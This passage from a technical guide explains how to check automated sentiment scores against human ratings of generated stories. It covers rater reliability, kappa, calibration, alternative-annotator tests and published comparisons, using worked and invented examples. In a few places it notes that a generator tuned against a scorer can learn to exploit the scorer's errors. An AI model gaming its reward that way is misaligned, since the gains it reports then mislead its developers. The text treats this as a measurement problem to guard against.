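| Every possible pair, once | 19,900 | 39,800 | The order of the stories |
| 400 sets of four, once | 400 | 1,600 | The order and rough spacing within this batch |

Two generators can be compared without judging every possible pair of stories. If each generator writes one continuation for each of 100 openings, pairing them by opening gives 100 pairs. That is enough for a first estimate of how often readers find the tuned model's story happier, but not to show whether either story is happy.

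Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared four-way choices with ratings on a nine-point scale for 3,207 words and short phrases. They randomly split the answers for each format into two halves, computed scores from each half, and correlated the two sets of scores. With the same number of answers, the correlation was 0.98 for four-way choices and 0.95 for ratings. The gap was much larger for positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlations were 0.79 and 0.17. Raters who saw the same term again on the rating scale minutes or days later gave it a different rating 37% of the time.

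Four-way choices needed only 30% as many answers as marks to reach 0.95. That advantage mostly disappears with stories, because Kiritchenko and Mohammad count a choice among four items as one answer. Three choices per item require reading twelve items, while ten marks require reading ten. Reading time matters little for single words, but four 400-word stories take several minutes to read. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) extended four-way choices to whole tweets, which are still short. A better reason to use comparisons for stories is that they may help with difficult texts, as they did with negated phrases.

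Best–worst scores also measure positivity only relative to the other stories in the batch. Annotators pick one "most positive" and one "least positive" story from every set, so the average score over a balanced batch is always zero, even if every story is tragic. If a team scored the base model's stories in one batch and the tuned model's in another, both would average zero. To compare the models, the team has to mix their stories within the sets.

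In *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2018) had crowdworkers rate sentences that seven systems had rewritten to change their sentiment or style. They found that ratings depended largely on the other sentences in the batch and on the examples in the instructions. They therefore showed the same worker every system's version of a sentence, and they warn against comparing results across datasets. Human-written versions averaged 4.5 out of 5 for sentiment on restaurant and other business reviews but 3.7 on Amazon reviews, and some of that gap may come from the batches.

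A team that has the base model's stories rated in March and the tuned model's in June may miss a real increase in positivity because the June raters have adjusted to happier stories. Rating all the stories together avoids this, although very cheerful stories may then make the others seem gloomier than they would alone. If separate batches are unavoidable, the team can include the same twenty human-written stories in each and check whether their ratings change.

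### Choosing and presenting the stories

The sample should include stories from both generators, written from the same openings, and cover the whole range of scores. It should also include extra stories from the top of the range, because reward training and best-of-n both push output towards it. In a random sample of 200 base-model stories, only about two would come from the top 1% of scores, which is too few to tell whether readers also judge them the happiest.

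The team must correct for these extra stories when calculating averages. Suppose half the rated stories come from the top tenth of scores and average 5, while the rest average 3. The plain average is 4, but giving the top tenth its proper weight of one tenth lowers it to 3.2. The team should also keep broken and repetitive stories in the sample, since removing them would make whichever generator writes more of them look better than it is.

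Raters should not know which generator wrote a story or what score it received, and each rater should see the stories in a different random order. Raters may still recognise the tuned model if it ends every story with the same stock phrase. In *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (Harel-Canada, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), raters guessed whether a person or a language model wrote each story. Once all the ratings are in, a team can similarly ask raters which of its two generators wrote each story and check whether they do better than chance.

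Raters should answer separate questions about positivity and coherence. Otherwise, if they give a garbled but cheerful story a 2, the team cannot tell whether they found it sad or incoherent. In *Affect-LM*, Ghosh, Chollet and colleagues (2017) asked raters to judge emotion and grammar separately in sentences from a generator with adjustable emotional strength. As the strength of positive emotion increased, raters found the sentences more positive, but at the highest setting the grammar was significantly worse. A single combined question would have made these effects hard to separate. Raters also need a way to say that a text makes too little sense to judge.

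Even separate questions do not guarantee independent answers. In *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022) had three crowdworkers rate each of 1,056 stories on six qualities, and the ratings for coherence and engagement were more strongly correlated than those for any other pair. Coherent stories may be more engaging, but a rater who dislikes a story may also mark it down on everything.

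Quality checks help if they do not select raters for a particular opinion. Chhun and colleagues rejected answers given in under 30 seconds and asked workers to name the first character in the story, to test whether they had read it. Buechel and Hahn used check sentences that an automatic word list rated as highly emotional, although three students set the acceptable ratings. A validation study should not use a scorer even to choose the check sentences. If the team excludes raters who disagree with the scorer on those sentences, the remaining raters will agree with it more than ordinary readers do.

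The best number of raters per story depends on the purpose. A team with 600 ratings to spend on comparing two generators' average positivity will learn more from 600 stories rated once each than from 120 stories rated five times, because each rating adds a new story. A team testing whether automated scores agree with human judgements on individual stories needs several ratings per story, because the noise in a single rater's scores would hide much of the agreement. For either purpose, at least some stories need two ratings so that the team can measure how consistent its raters are.

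### Measuring rater reliability

Two common measures of rater reliability are Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation. Alpha compares the disagreement within texts with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For numerical ratings, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same text. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the whole dataset. Suppose two raters give the first story 2 and 3, the second 4 and 4, and the third 6 and 5. The observed disagreement is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. The expected disagreement, averaged over all fifteen pairs of ratings, is 4. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.67/4 = 0.83. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that two ratings of the same story are no closer than two ratings drawn at random.

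Alpha also depends on how much the stories vary in positivity. If all of them are mildly pleasant, the expected disagreement is small, and alpha can be low even when raters are never more than a point apart.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between texts. For single ratings:

ICC = V(texts) / [V(texts) + V(raters) + V(error)]

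V stands for variance. V(raters) reflects some raters being more generous than others, and V(error) is everything else. This version, ICC(2,1), measures the reliability of one rating. For the average of k raters, the last two terms are divided by k, so the average is more reliable than any single rating. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has approximately this reliability:

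R = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

If a single rating has a reliability of r = 0.5, the average of two raters' ratings has a reliability of 0.67, the average of three 0.75 and the average of five 0.83. A reliability figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper says whether it refers to one rating or to an average.

### The ceiling on agreement

Noise in the ratings limits how well any scorer can correlate with them. Let T be the average mark a story would get from an unlimited number of raters, and let X = T + E be the average from the few raters the team has, where E is random error. The reliability R is Var(T)/Var(X). Suppose a perfect scorer returns exactly T. Because E is unrelated to T, the covariance of T and X is just Var(T), so:

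correlation(T, X) = Var(T) / √[Var(T) × Var(X)] = √[Var(T) / Var(X)] = √R

If the average rating has a reliability of 0.6, a perfect scorer will correlate with it at about √0.6 = 0.77. An imperfect scorer's correlation shrinks by the same factor, so an observed correlation of 0.6 implies a correlation of about 0.6/0.77 = 0.78 with the true score, the average that unlimited raters would give. In a small sample, the observed correlation can exceed 0.77 by chance. The formula also treats any mistake that all raters share as part of the true score, so it doesn't correct the error if everyone skims for happy words.

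This table applies both formulas to published figures, treating alpha as the reliability of one rating. *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (2026) reports the figures for Facebook posts and for Buechel and Hahn's sentences.

| Texts and question | Ratings per text | Reliability of one | Reliability of the average | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated sentences, positivity (Ghosh and colleagues) | 2 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
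| Facebook posts, positivity | 2 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| EmoBank sentences, positivity | 10 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories, strength of emotion evoked (Harel-Canada and colleagues) | 5 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Stories, coherence (Chhun and colleagues) | 3 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.54 |

Only the top three rows concern positivity, and none of them covers whole stories. Ghosh and colleagues found almost the same alpha for grammar (0.505) as for positivity (0.510), so their raters had no special difficulty with emotion. The EmoBank row lists ten ratings per sentence, which suggests that it pools the writer and reader questions. If so, some of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions.

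EmoBank also shows how much the choice of agreement measure matters. Buechel and Hahn's correlations of 0.70 and 0.74 look much better than an alpha of 0.34, but they compare each rater with an average that includes that rater's own score. With five raters, this would produce a correlation of about 0.45 even if everyone answered at random. If two raters typically correlated at 0.34, it would produce about 0.69, so the correlations are consistent with the alpha.

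The two story studies used very different raters. Harel-Canada and colleagues chose five students from 47 applicants, gave them a training session, and had them rate 97 stories in batches of 20. Each student spent about eight hours and received $100. Chhun and colleagues paid crowdworkers $0.28 a story for about two minutes' work. Training and time may explain part of the difference in reliability, but the questions and the stories also differed. Carefully selected students are also less typical readers, so their ratings, though more reliable, may be less relevant.

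Four-way choices can also be noisy. In the story experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, the researchers agreed with one another on which continuation to pick 60% of the time, but with the hired labellers only 38% of the time. Chance agreement would be 25%.

Human raters, like some of the automated judges in Han and Kim's study, can agree far better on generators' average ratings than on single texts. In *EvolvR* (2025), four experts rated generated stories. The ratings of any two experts correlated above 0.91 when averaged by generator, but only at about 0.5 to 0.6 on individual stories. The experts used existing human ratings as a reference, which may have raised both figures. A ceiling based on agreement about single stories therefore should not be applied to a ranking of generators.

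### A validation study from 2026

In *GenAI-DBT*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a sentiment classifier in a 30-day trial with university students, comparing a general chatbot with one designed around dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), a treatment that teaches people to manage their emotions. The classifier gives probabilities for negative, neutral and positive, which they turned into a score from 0 to 10 by counting neutral as 5 and positive as 10. For each session, they subtracted the score of the student's first message from that of the last.

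To check the classifier's scores, Ye and colleagues sampled 34 of the 340 usable sessions, in proportion to the two chatbots and the three ten-day phases of the trial. The sample had 14 sessions with the general chatbot and 20 with the DBT chatbot, with two messages from each session, or 68 in total. Two raters who could read both Chinese and English marked each message on the same scale from 0 to 10. They did not know the chatbot, the day, the classifier's score or each other's marks. Ye and colleagues also randomised the order of the messages within each pair, so the raters did not know which came first. Otherwise, a rater who expected students to feel better after a session could have given the second message a higher mark.

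| Comparison | Messages | Change from first to last |
|---|---|---|
| ICC between the two raters | 0.80 | not reported |
| ICC between scorer and average rating | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Average error, in points | 0.97 | 1.25 |
| Same direction of change | does not apply | 82% |

The scorer's 0.82 measures its agreement with the average of two raters, while the human figure of 0.80 measures the raters' agreement with each other, so the two figures don't show that the scorer is better than a human rater. Averaging two raters raises the reliability to about 0.89, which puts the ceiling for a scorer at about 0.94. A perfect scorer should therefore do clearly better than this one did.

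Testing the change was a good decision because the trial's claim was about change. The story team can do the same by giving raters two continuations of one opening, one from each generator, and checking whether the difference in sentiment scores matches the difference in the raters' marks.

The sample can show that the scorer is broadly sensible on these messages, but it gives only imprecise estimates. The 95% interval for the scorer's ICC runs from 0.65 to 0.95. The 82% is 28 of 34 sessions, with a standard interval of about 66% to 92%.

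The sample provides even weaker evidence on whether the scorer makes the same errors for both chatbots. In the full trial, messages became more positive by 4.3 points with the DBT chatbot and 1.6 with the general one, a gap of 2.7. If the scorer's errors are roughly normally distributed, 14 and 20 sessions can measure the difference in its average error between the chatbots only to within about 1.1 points either way. Samples this size could rule out scorer error as the explanation for the whole gap, but not for a third of it. Ye and colleagues report agreement only for the two chatbots together. The story team likewise needs to know whether the scorer overrates the tuned model's stories more than the base model's.

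People wrote the messages, and nobody had trained a generator to raise the scores, so the results do not apply to a tuned model's stories. The students' own mood ratings did not differ significantly between the chatbots, and Ye and colleagues treat the scores as a measure of language, not of feelings.

### When disagreement is informative

The reliability formulas treat disagreement as error, but raters may disagree because they read a story differently. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) attributes conflicting evaluations of AI creative writing partly to readers' profiles. In Rosa's story, one reader may be pleased that she recovers, and another annoyed that things turn out so well for her after she was rude to everyone.

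A team can separate these cases by asking some raters to mark the same stories again a week later. Careless errors will mostly change, while real differences in reading should persist. The team can also make the question more precise. Suppose the marks for Rosa's story split into a group of 2s and a group of 6s. If the split disappears once the question mentions the ending, the original question was ambiguous. If it remains, the readers differ. Short explanations from raters also help, and an anonymous label for each rater shows whether the same people differ from the majority across stories. EmoBank has no such labels, so nobody can check this from its published ratings.

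Some instructions hide disagreement between raters. Mohammad tells raters to choose the answer that most people would agree with, and Buechel and Hahn ask about an average reader. This makes ratings more consistent, but a rater who finds a story bleak may instead report what they think other people would feel. A team that wants to know how actual readers respond should ask for the rater's own reaction and expect lower reliability.

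Averaging ratings can hide disagreement between readers. A story that everyone rates 4 has the same average as one that half the readers rate 1 and the other half rate 7. Suppose every reader gives the base model's stories a 4, while 60% give the tuned model's stories a 6 and 40% give them a 3. The average rises to 4.8, even though 40% of readers find the tuned model's stories less positive.

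## How to measure agreement and calibration

A team can use many statistics to compare automated scores with human ratings of the same stories, and two of these statistics can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. The right choice depends on how the team plans to use the scorer.

| Statistic | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | How closely scores and marks follow a straight line | Whether scores are too high or too low overall |
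| Spearman correlation | How similarly scorer and raters order the stories | The overall level and the size of the differences |
| Pairwise accuracy | How often the scorer picks the story that raters find happier | How much happier it is |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement on labels such as "positive", beyond chance | Differences between stories with the same label |
| Mean signed error | Whether scores are too high or too low on average | The order of the stories, and errors that cancel out |
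| System-level rank correlation | Whether scorer and raters rank generators alike | Errors on single stories, and the gaps between generators |
| Agreement on change | Whether human positivity rises when the score does | Whether either generator's stories are happy |

### Agreement on single stories

Suppose raters give five stories average marks of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 out of 7, and a scorer gives them 0.10, 0.60, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99. With x for a story's score, y for its mark, and x̄ and ȳ for the averages, the Pearson correlation is:

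r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here Pearson's r is 0.89 rather than 1 because the scores bunch up near the top while the marks rise evenly. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks, and it is exactly 1 because the scorer and the raters put the stories in the same order.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the scorer orders as the raters do. All ten pairs match in this example, so the accuracy is 100%. Without ties, Kendall's tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1. A paper should state how it counts ties. If a tie earns half a point, a scorer that gives every story the same number gets 50%.

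None of these figures reveals that the scores are too high. To see that, the team can convert the marks to the scorer's range, with 1 becoming 0 and 7 becoming 1, and calculate:

mean signed error = average of (score − converted mark)

The converted human marks average 0.50 and the automated scores average 0.72, so the signed error is +0.22. If the score is a probability, the conversion is partly arbitrary, so a single signed error means little on its own. A difference in signed error between two generators still matters a great deal.

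Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so the most suitable measure of agreement is pairwise accuracy among continuations of the same opening. A team that reports average scores also needs the signed error.

### When almost every story is cheerful

Many teams simply label each story positive or not and count how often scorer and raters agree. Here are invented results for 100 stories:

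| | Scorer: positive | Scorer: not positive |
|---|---|---|
| Raters: positive | 86 | 4 |
| Raters: not positive | 9 | 1 |

Raw agreement is 87%, which sounds good. But the raters called 90 stories positive and the scorer 95. If they had handed out those labels at random, they would both have said "positive" for 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of stories and both "not positive" for 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%, so chance agreement is 86%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining gap the scorer closes:

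κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.87 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) ≈ 0.07

A program that labelled every story positive would agree with the raters on 90 stories, three more than this scorer, but would have a kappa of 0.

When most stories are happy, kappa is lower because chance agreement is higher. A scorer that mislabels 13% of happy stories and 13% of unhappy ones always has 87% raw agreement, but its kappa is 0.74 if half the stories are happy, 0.51 if 90% are, and 0.18 if 98% are. The scorer in the table has a kappa well below 0.51 because it also missed nine of the ten unhappy stories.

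Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items, an effect statisticians have argued about since Feinstein and Cicchetti described it in 1990. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which rates summaries of court rulings, two sets of ratings matched exactly 78.6% of the time but had a kappa of −0.11. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa was 0.000 wherever one annotator had given every item the same label. That study also reports Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa, which stayed high, and concludes that its annotators were reliable. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) instead favours kappa. Its raw agreement was 95.1% and its chance agreement 93.0%, and it calls the resulting kappa of 0.29 the more honest figure.

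*Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) describes the underlying dispute. Gwet objects that kappa's estimate of chance agreement assumes that raters assign every rating at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to show with any measure when the items are nearly all alike. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of positive labels. For the 100 stories, q is 0.925 and AC1 is 0.85, which is lower than the 0.89 for the program that labels everything positive.

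A statistic that ranks that program higher is a poor guide to choosing a reward. AC1 can still help show whether raters worked carefully, but the team needs to know whether the scorer detects unhappy stories, and kappa at least provides a warning sign here. It is clearest to report the two rates separately. The scorer called about 96% of the happy stories positive and 90% of the unhappy ones. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives Youden's J, which is 0.06. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) shows that J is the fraction of a true difference that remains in the scorer's labels. If a tuned model raised the share of happy stories from 90% to 100%, the scorer's share of positive labels would rise only from 95.0% to 95.6%, assuming the scorer's error rates are the same on both models' stories.

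The team cannot be sure how bad this scorer is, because the sample has only ten unhappy stories. The scorer caught one of them, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%. Measuring a rate near one half to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 unhappy stories, and finding that many would take about 960 randomly sampled stories. Adding more gloomy openings to the sample would take much less work.

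### Wide ranges and mixed generators

A correlation depends on the stories as well as on the scorer. If a score equals human positivity plus random error, then:

r = s / √(s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of human positivity across the stories, and e is the standard deviation of the scorer's error. Suppose e is one mark. The correlation is 0.89 on a collection that runs from tragedies to comedies, with s = 2, but 0.45 on a generator's usual output, with s = 0.5, even though the scorer's errors are the same size. A team that validates its scorer on a deliberately varied set will therefore see a higher correlation than the scorer can achieve on the similar stories it has to compare during training. A reported correlation should include the standard deviation of the ratings, so that readers can tell how varied the stories were.

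Pooling stories from several generators can widen the range in the same way. Here the invented scores and marks run in opposite directions within each generator:

| | Scores of three stories | Raters' marks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 3, 2, 1 | −1 |
| Generator B | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 7, 6, 5 | −1 |
| Both together | all six | all six | 0.79 |

The pooled figure is high only because generator B's stories are, on the whole, happier and higher-scoring. A team using this scorer to choose among generator A's stories would always pick the least happy one.

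Published correlations often pool texts from different generators. Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024), in *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, compared language models with the crowdworkers from Chhun's earlier study, who rated six qualities of stories but not positivity. Across all stories and generators, their best judge, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, had an average Kendall correlation of 0.25 with the human ratings. Differences between generators may account for some of even that modest correlation. They chose not to compare stories within each prompt, because two stories from one prompt need not resemble each other. That is a fair reason for evaluating stories in general this way, but not for choosing a reward this way.

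### Ranking whole generators

System-level agreement compares one average score and one average mark per generator. Chhun and colleagues found a much higher correlation at this level. Their best judge reached 0.70, close to the 0.73 that a single rater achieved against the average of all raters. (That average included the rater's own marks, which flatters the human figure.)

Comparing generators by their average scores leaves few data points. Seven generators form 21 pairs, and a scorer that orders 17 of them correctly has a Kendall's tau of 0.62. A random ranking would do at least that well 3.5% of the time and would land at least that far from zero in either direction 6.9% of the time, so the result would miss the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test. A Pearson correlation of 0.8 has a standard 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.97 over seven generators, and from 0.72 to 0.86 over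 100 stories.

One bad generator can also produce most of the correlation. Suppose the scorer's averages for six generators are unrelated to the raters' averages, with a standard deviation of 1 on each measure. If a seventh generator writes gibberish and falls 5 points below the mean of the other six on both measures, the Pearson correlation rises from 0 to 0.78, though the scorer still cannot rank the six generators that anyone would consider using. Recalculating the correlation with each generator left out in turn shows how much it depends on that one generator. Rank correlations are less sensitive to such an outlier, but it can still affect them.

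Chhun and colleagues tested whether their judge's correlation of 0.70 was significantly higher than the 0.57 of the best older metrics. They used the Williams test, which compares two correlations that involve the same human ratings and allows for the similarity between the two scorers. At the system level, every p-value was above 0.11. They point out that averages contain more information than single ratings. Averaging does make each generator's score more precise, but the study still ranked only about ten generators.

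### Agreement on change

A team that has trained a generator has only two systems to compare, so a rank correlation is useless. The signed error is more informative, because of a simple identity:

change in average score = change in human positivity + change in mean signed error

The invented generator's average score rose from 0.50 to 0.98 while its average human mark fell from 4 to 3. On the 0–1 scale, human positivity fell by 0.17 and the signed error grew by 0.65, which gives the reported rise of 0.48. If the scorer had overrated both models' stories by the same amount, the error would have cancelled out of the comparison, so a team can tolerate a constant error but not one that grows during training.

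If raters have marked both generators' continuations of each opening, the team can also count how often the score and the mark change in the same direction. Like raw agreement, this count can be high by chance. If the scorer prefers the tuned model's story for 95 of 100 openings and the raters prefer it for 80, they will agree on 77% by chance. Ye and colleagues found 82% agreement on direction for their therapy chatbots, which needs the same caution. The average score rose on every observed day with the DBT chatbot and on 82% of days with the general one, so agreement on direction would often occur by chance. Their other measures of agreement on change do not have this problem.

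Correlating the changes in score with the changes in mark shows whether the scorer identifies the openings where the tuned model improved most, but not whether the model improved at all. Adding 0.3 to every tuned-model score would leave the correlation unchanged.

### Intervals and sample sizes

The bootstrap gives a confidence interval for almost any of these statistics. The team draws 100 stories at random from its 100, returning each to the pool after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the statistic on this sample, repeats both steps several thousand times, and uses the range containing the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

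For the kappa of 0.07, this interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.3. It is wide partly because the scorer and raters agreed on "not positive" for only one story, which is missing from 37% of the bootstrap samples. An interval this wide makes the kappa unsuitable for choosing between two scorers.

The team should resample the units its claim generalises over. If both generators continued the same openings, it should resample openings and keep both stories for each one, along with all their ratings. Resampling stories shows how stable a ranking of seven generators is, but gives no information about an eighth.

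A team can also work out in advance how many stories it needs. Suppose it wants to know whether the scorer overrates the tuned model's stories more than the base model's. For each opening, it converts both scores to the raters' scale and subtracts the base story's error from the tuned story's error. The number of openings required for an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference δ, at the usual 5% significance level, is:

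n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × SD / δ]²

SD is the standard deviation of these differences, which a pilot study of 20 or 30 openings can estimate roughly. If it is 1.5 marks, detecting a difference of half a mark takes 71 openings, or 142 stories. Detecting a quarter of a mark takes about 280 openings, since halving the difference quadruples the sample. If the reported gain is equivalent to half a mark, a study that can detect only differences of half a mark or more could miss an error large enough to explain most of the gain.

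Estimating a correlation of about 0.6 to within 0.1 takes around 160 stories. Noisy ratings also lower the correlation through the reliability ceiling, which collecting more stories does not raise.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely scores match the share of stories that raters call positive. If a scorer is well calibrated, raters will call about 80% of the stories with scores near 0.8 positive. To check this, the team sorts the stories into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share that raters called positive. The invented figures below cover 100 stories.

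| Score range | Stories | Average score | Share raters called positive | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 50 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

A reliability diagram plots the positive share in each of these bins against the bin's average score. A perfectly calibrated scorer's points lie on the diagonal. Here the low bin lies above the diagonal and the other two lie below it, which is the usual pattern for an overconfident classifier, whose scores are too extreme in both directions.

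Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of stories in its bin:

ECE = Σ (stories in bin / all stories) × |average score − positive share|

= 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.17 = 0.15

A low ECE does not make a scorer useful. Raters called 66 of these stories positive, so a program that gave every story 0.66 would have an ECE of zero but could not tell any two stories apart. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and it tends to be too high in small samples because chance gaps count as errors. In a bin of 20 stories where half should be positive, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.09, so the gap of 0.10 in the lowest bin above is weak evidence of miscalibration. *Balanced Accuracy* mentions the Kuiper statistic, which measures calibration over the whole range of probabilities, as an alternative for teams that average predicted scores.

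### Recalibration

A team with human labels can correct the scores without retraining the scorer. Platt scaling converts each score to its logit z, then fits two numbers, a and b, to the labels:

new probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

For the table above, a = 0.41 and b = −0.05 work almost perfectly, turning the average scores of 0.30, 0.75 and 0.97 into 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80. An a below 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle. Real data rarely fit so neatly, and the team should measure the new calibration error on stories it did not use for fitting.

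Isotonic regression is more flexible than Platt scaling because it can fit a curve of any shape that never goes down. Suppose five equal-sized bins, in order of rising score, have positive shares of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The second and third shares are out of order, so the method averages them and assigns 0.45 to both bins. Isotonic regression needs more labels than Platt scaling and may fit steps to noise. It also creates ties, which are harmless when reporting results but a problem when the score is used as a reward.

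Neither method can repair a wrong ordering. Platt scaling with a positive coefficient a never changes which of two stories scores higher, and isotonic regression can at most turn a difference into a tie. If readers find Anna's story happier than Ben's but the scorer rates Ben's higher, Anna's will not score higher after either correction. Best-of-n picks the same stories before and after Platt scaling. Recalibration can make a reported percentage more accurate, but a team whose reward ranks stories badly needs a different scorer.

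Good calibration on reviews does not guarantee good calibration on stories, for two reasons. First, the share of positive texts may differ. Suppose half the reviews in a classifier's test set were positive, as were half of those it scored 0.5. If 90% of a generator's stories are positive, and the same words are equally strong evidence of positivity in stories as in reviews, a story that scores 0.5 has a 90% chance of being positive. Platt scaling can correct this by changing the intercept b. Second, a word such as "devastating" may indicate something different in a story than in a film review. Recalibration can correct the average effect of such words, but it cannot identify the stories in which they mislead the classifier.

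A team has to check calibration separately for each generator. Suppose that, among stories scored near 0.8, raters call 95% of the base model's positive but only 65% of the tuned model's. With equal numbers from each, the pooled share is 80%, so the reliability diagram looks perfect at that score even though the two models' stories differ by 30 percentage points in their chance of being rated positive. A correction fitted to the base model's stories would make the tuned model's scores less accurate, raising 0.8 to 0.95 when raters call only 65% of those stories positive.

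### Could the scorer replace a rater?

Correlation and kappa have no agreed pass mark. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test that compares the scorer with human raters. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 texts.

The team leaves out one rater at a time and, for each story, checks whether the scorer or the omitted rater comes closer to the remaining raters. For numerical ratings, the team measures closeness by the root mean squared difference. Say three raters give a story 5, 6 and 3, and the scorer gives it 5. The scorer differs from the first two raters by 0.71, while the third rater differs from them by 2.55, so the scorer wins. It also beats the second rater. It ties with the first rater, who gave the same rating, and both get credit.

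Over all the stories, the scorer wins or ties a share ρ(scorer) of its comparisons with a given rater, and the rater wins or ties a share ρ(rater). A t-test then checks whether:

ρ(scorer) > ρ(rater) − ε

The allowance ε lets a scorer pass even if it is slightly worse than a person, because it is much cheaper. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.1 when the raters are crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts. They repeat the test for every rater, correct for running several tests, and accept the scorer if it passes against at least half of the raters. The choice of ε matters a lot, since in their experiments nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with ε above 0.3, and nearly all failed with ε below 0.05.

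Two of their ten datasets concern sentiment in restaurant reviews. All six of the 2024 models they tried, including small open ones, passed when predicting star ratings, and GPT-4o beat nine of the ten raters. The result is encouraging for reviews but is weak evidence about generated stories.

A sample of mostly cheerful stories is a problem for this test too. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that if raters gave 89% of texts the top mark, a model that always gave the top mark would pass, because nearly every comparison would be a tie. They suggest weighting each text by the inverse of how common its majority label is. With 90 happy stories and 10 unhappy ones, each unhappy story would then count nine times as much as a happy one. This weighting makes the estimate less precise. By their formula, those 100 stories carry only as much information as 36 equally weighted ones.

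The test also requires each rater to judge a fair number of stories. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated ten pairs each, which left too few ratings per person to run the test. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human ratings for each story, replaces one at random with the scorer's, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human panel and for the mixed one. It repeats this on bootstrap samples of the stories. The scorer passes if swapping it in raises disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than 10% in at least 95% of the samples. For example, if the human alpha is 0.40, the mixed panel's alpha has to stay above 0.34.

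In simulations with 100 items, this test accepted 88% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated raters and under 5% of those that were less accurate. Omar and colleagues also applied it to 18 recent models and 20 datasets. With a standard step-by-step prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations. The task mattered more than the model. All eleven text models passed on the restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about persuasion. A model that passes on reviews therefore still needs to be tested on stories.

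When raters barely agree, the permitted loss grows, and a model that answers at random can pass if the human alpha is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. They also warn that the test cannot detect errors that the model and raters share, and that a model can pass even if it fits part of the audience poorly. On a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, four models passed with all the raters pooled, but only one of them also passed within each of 13 demographic groups.

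Both tests are also limited for a team planning to train against the scorer, because they treat it as one more rater on a fixed set of texts. Raters' mistakes partly cancel when the team averages several people's marks, but a single scorer repeats its mistakes on every story, and the generator can learn to write stories that trigger them. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing each domain separately. Base-model and tuned-model stories should count as two domains, so passing on base-model stories does not show that the scorer would pass on the tuned model's.

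## How closely sentiment scores have matched human ratings

Published studies differ widely in how closely sentiment scores match human ratings. In the studies below, correlations range from 0.36 to 0.79 for single texts and from −0.04 to 0.99 for rankings of whole systems. Some scorers are better than others, but results also depend heavily on the texts, the treatment of mixed or neutral cases and the choice of statistic.

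### Short generated texts

In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used automated sentiment scores to test whether a language model writes more negative text about some occupations, countries and names than about others. To check those scores against human judgement, they had two annotators label each of 100 generated sentences as negative, positive, neither or mixed. They dropped every sentence that either annotator had called mixed, counted negative as 0, neither as 0.5 and positive as 1, and averaged the two annotators' ratings.

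A BERT classifier trained on film-review sentences had a Spearman correlation of 0.79 with the human labels. Google's commercial sentiment service reached 0.75 and a simple word list 0.67. The word-list score is the number of positive words divided by the number of positive and negative words, or 0.5 if there are neither. This is crude, because one positive word in an otherwise neutral sentence gives the maximum score of 1. On film-review sentences the list was right only 69.6% of the time, against 92.7% for BERT, so its 0.67 on generated text is respectable. The sample is too small to measure the gap between BERT and the word list well. The 95% intervals run roughly from 0.70 to 0.86 for BERT and from 0.54 to 0.77 for the word list.

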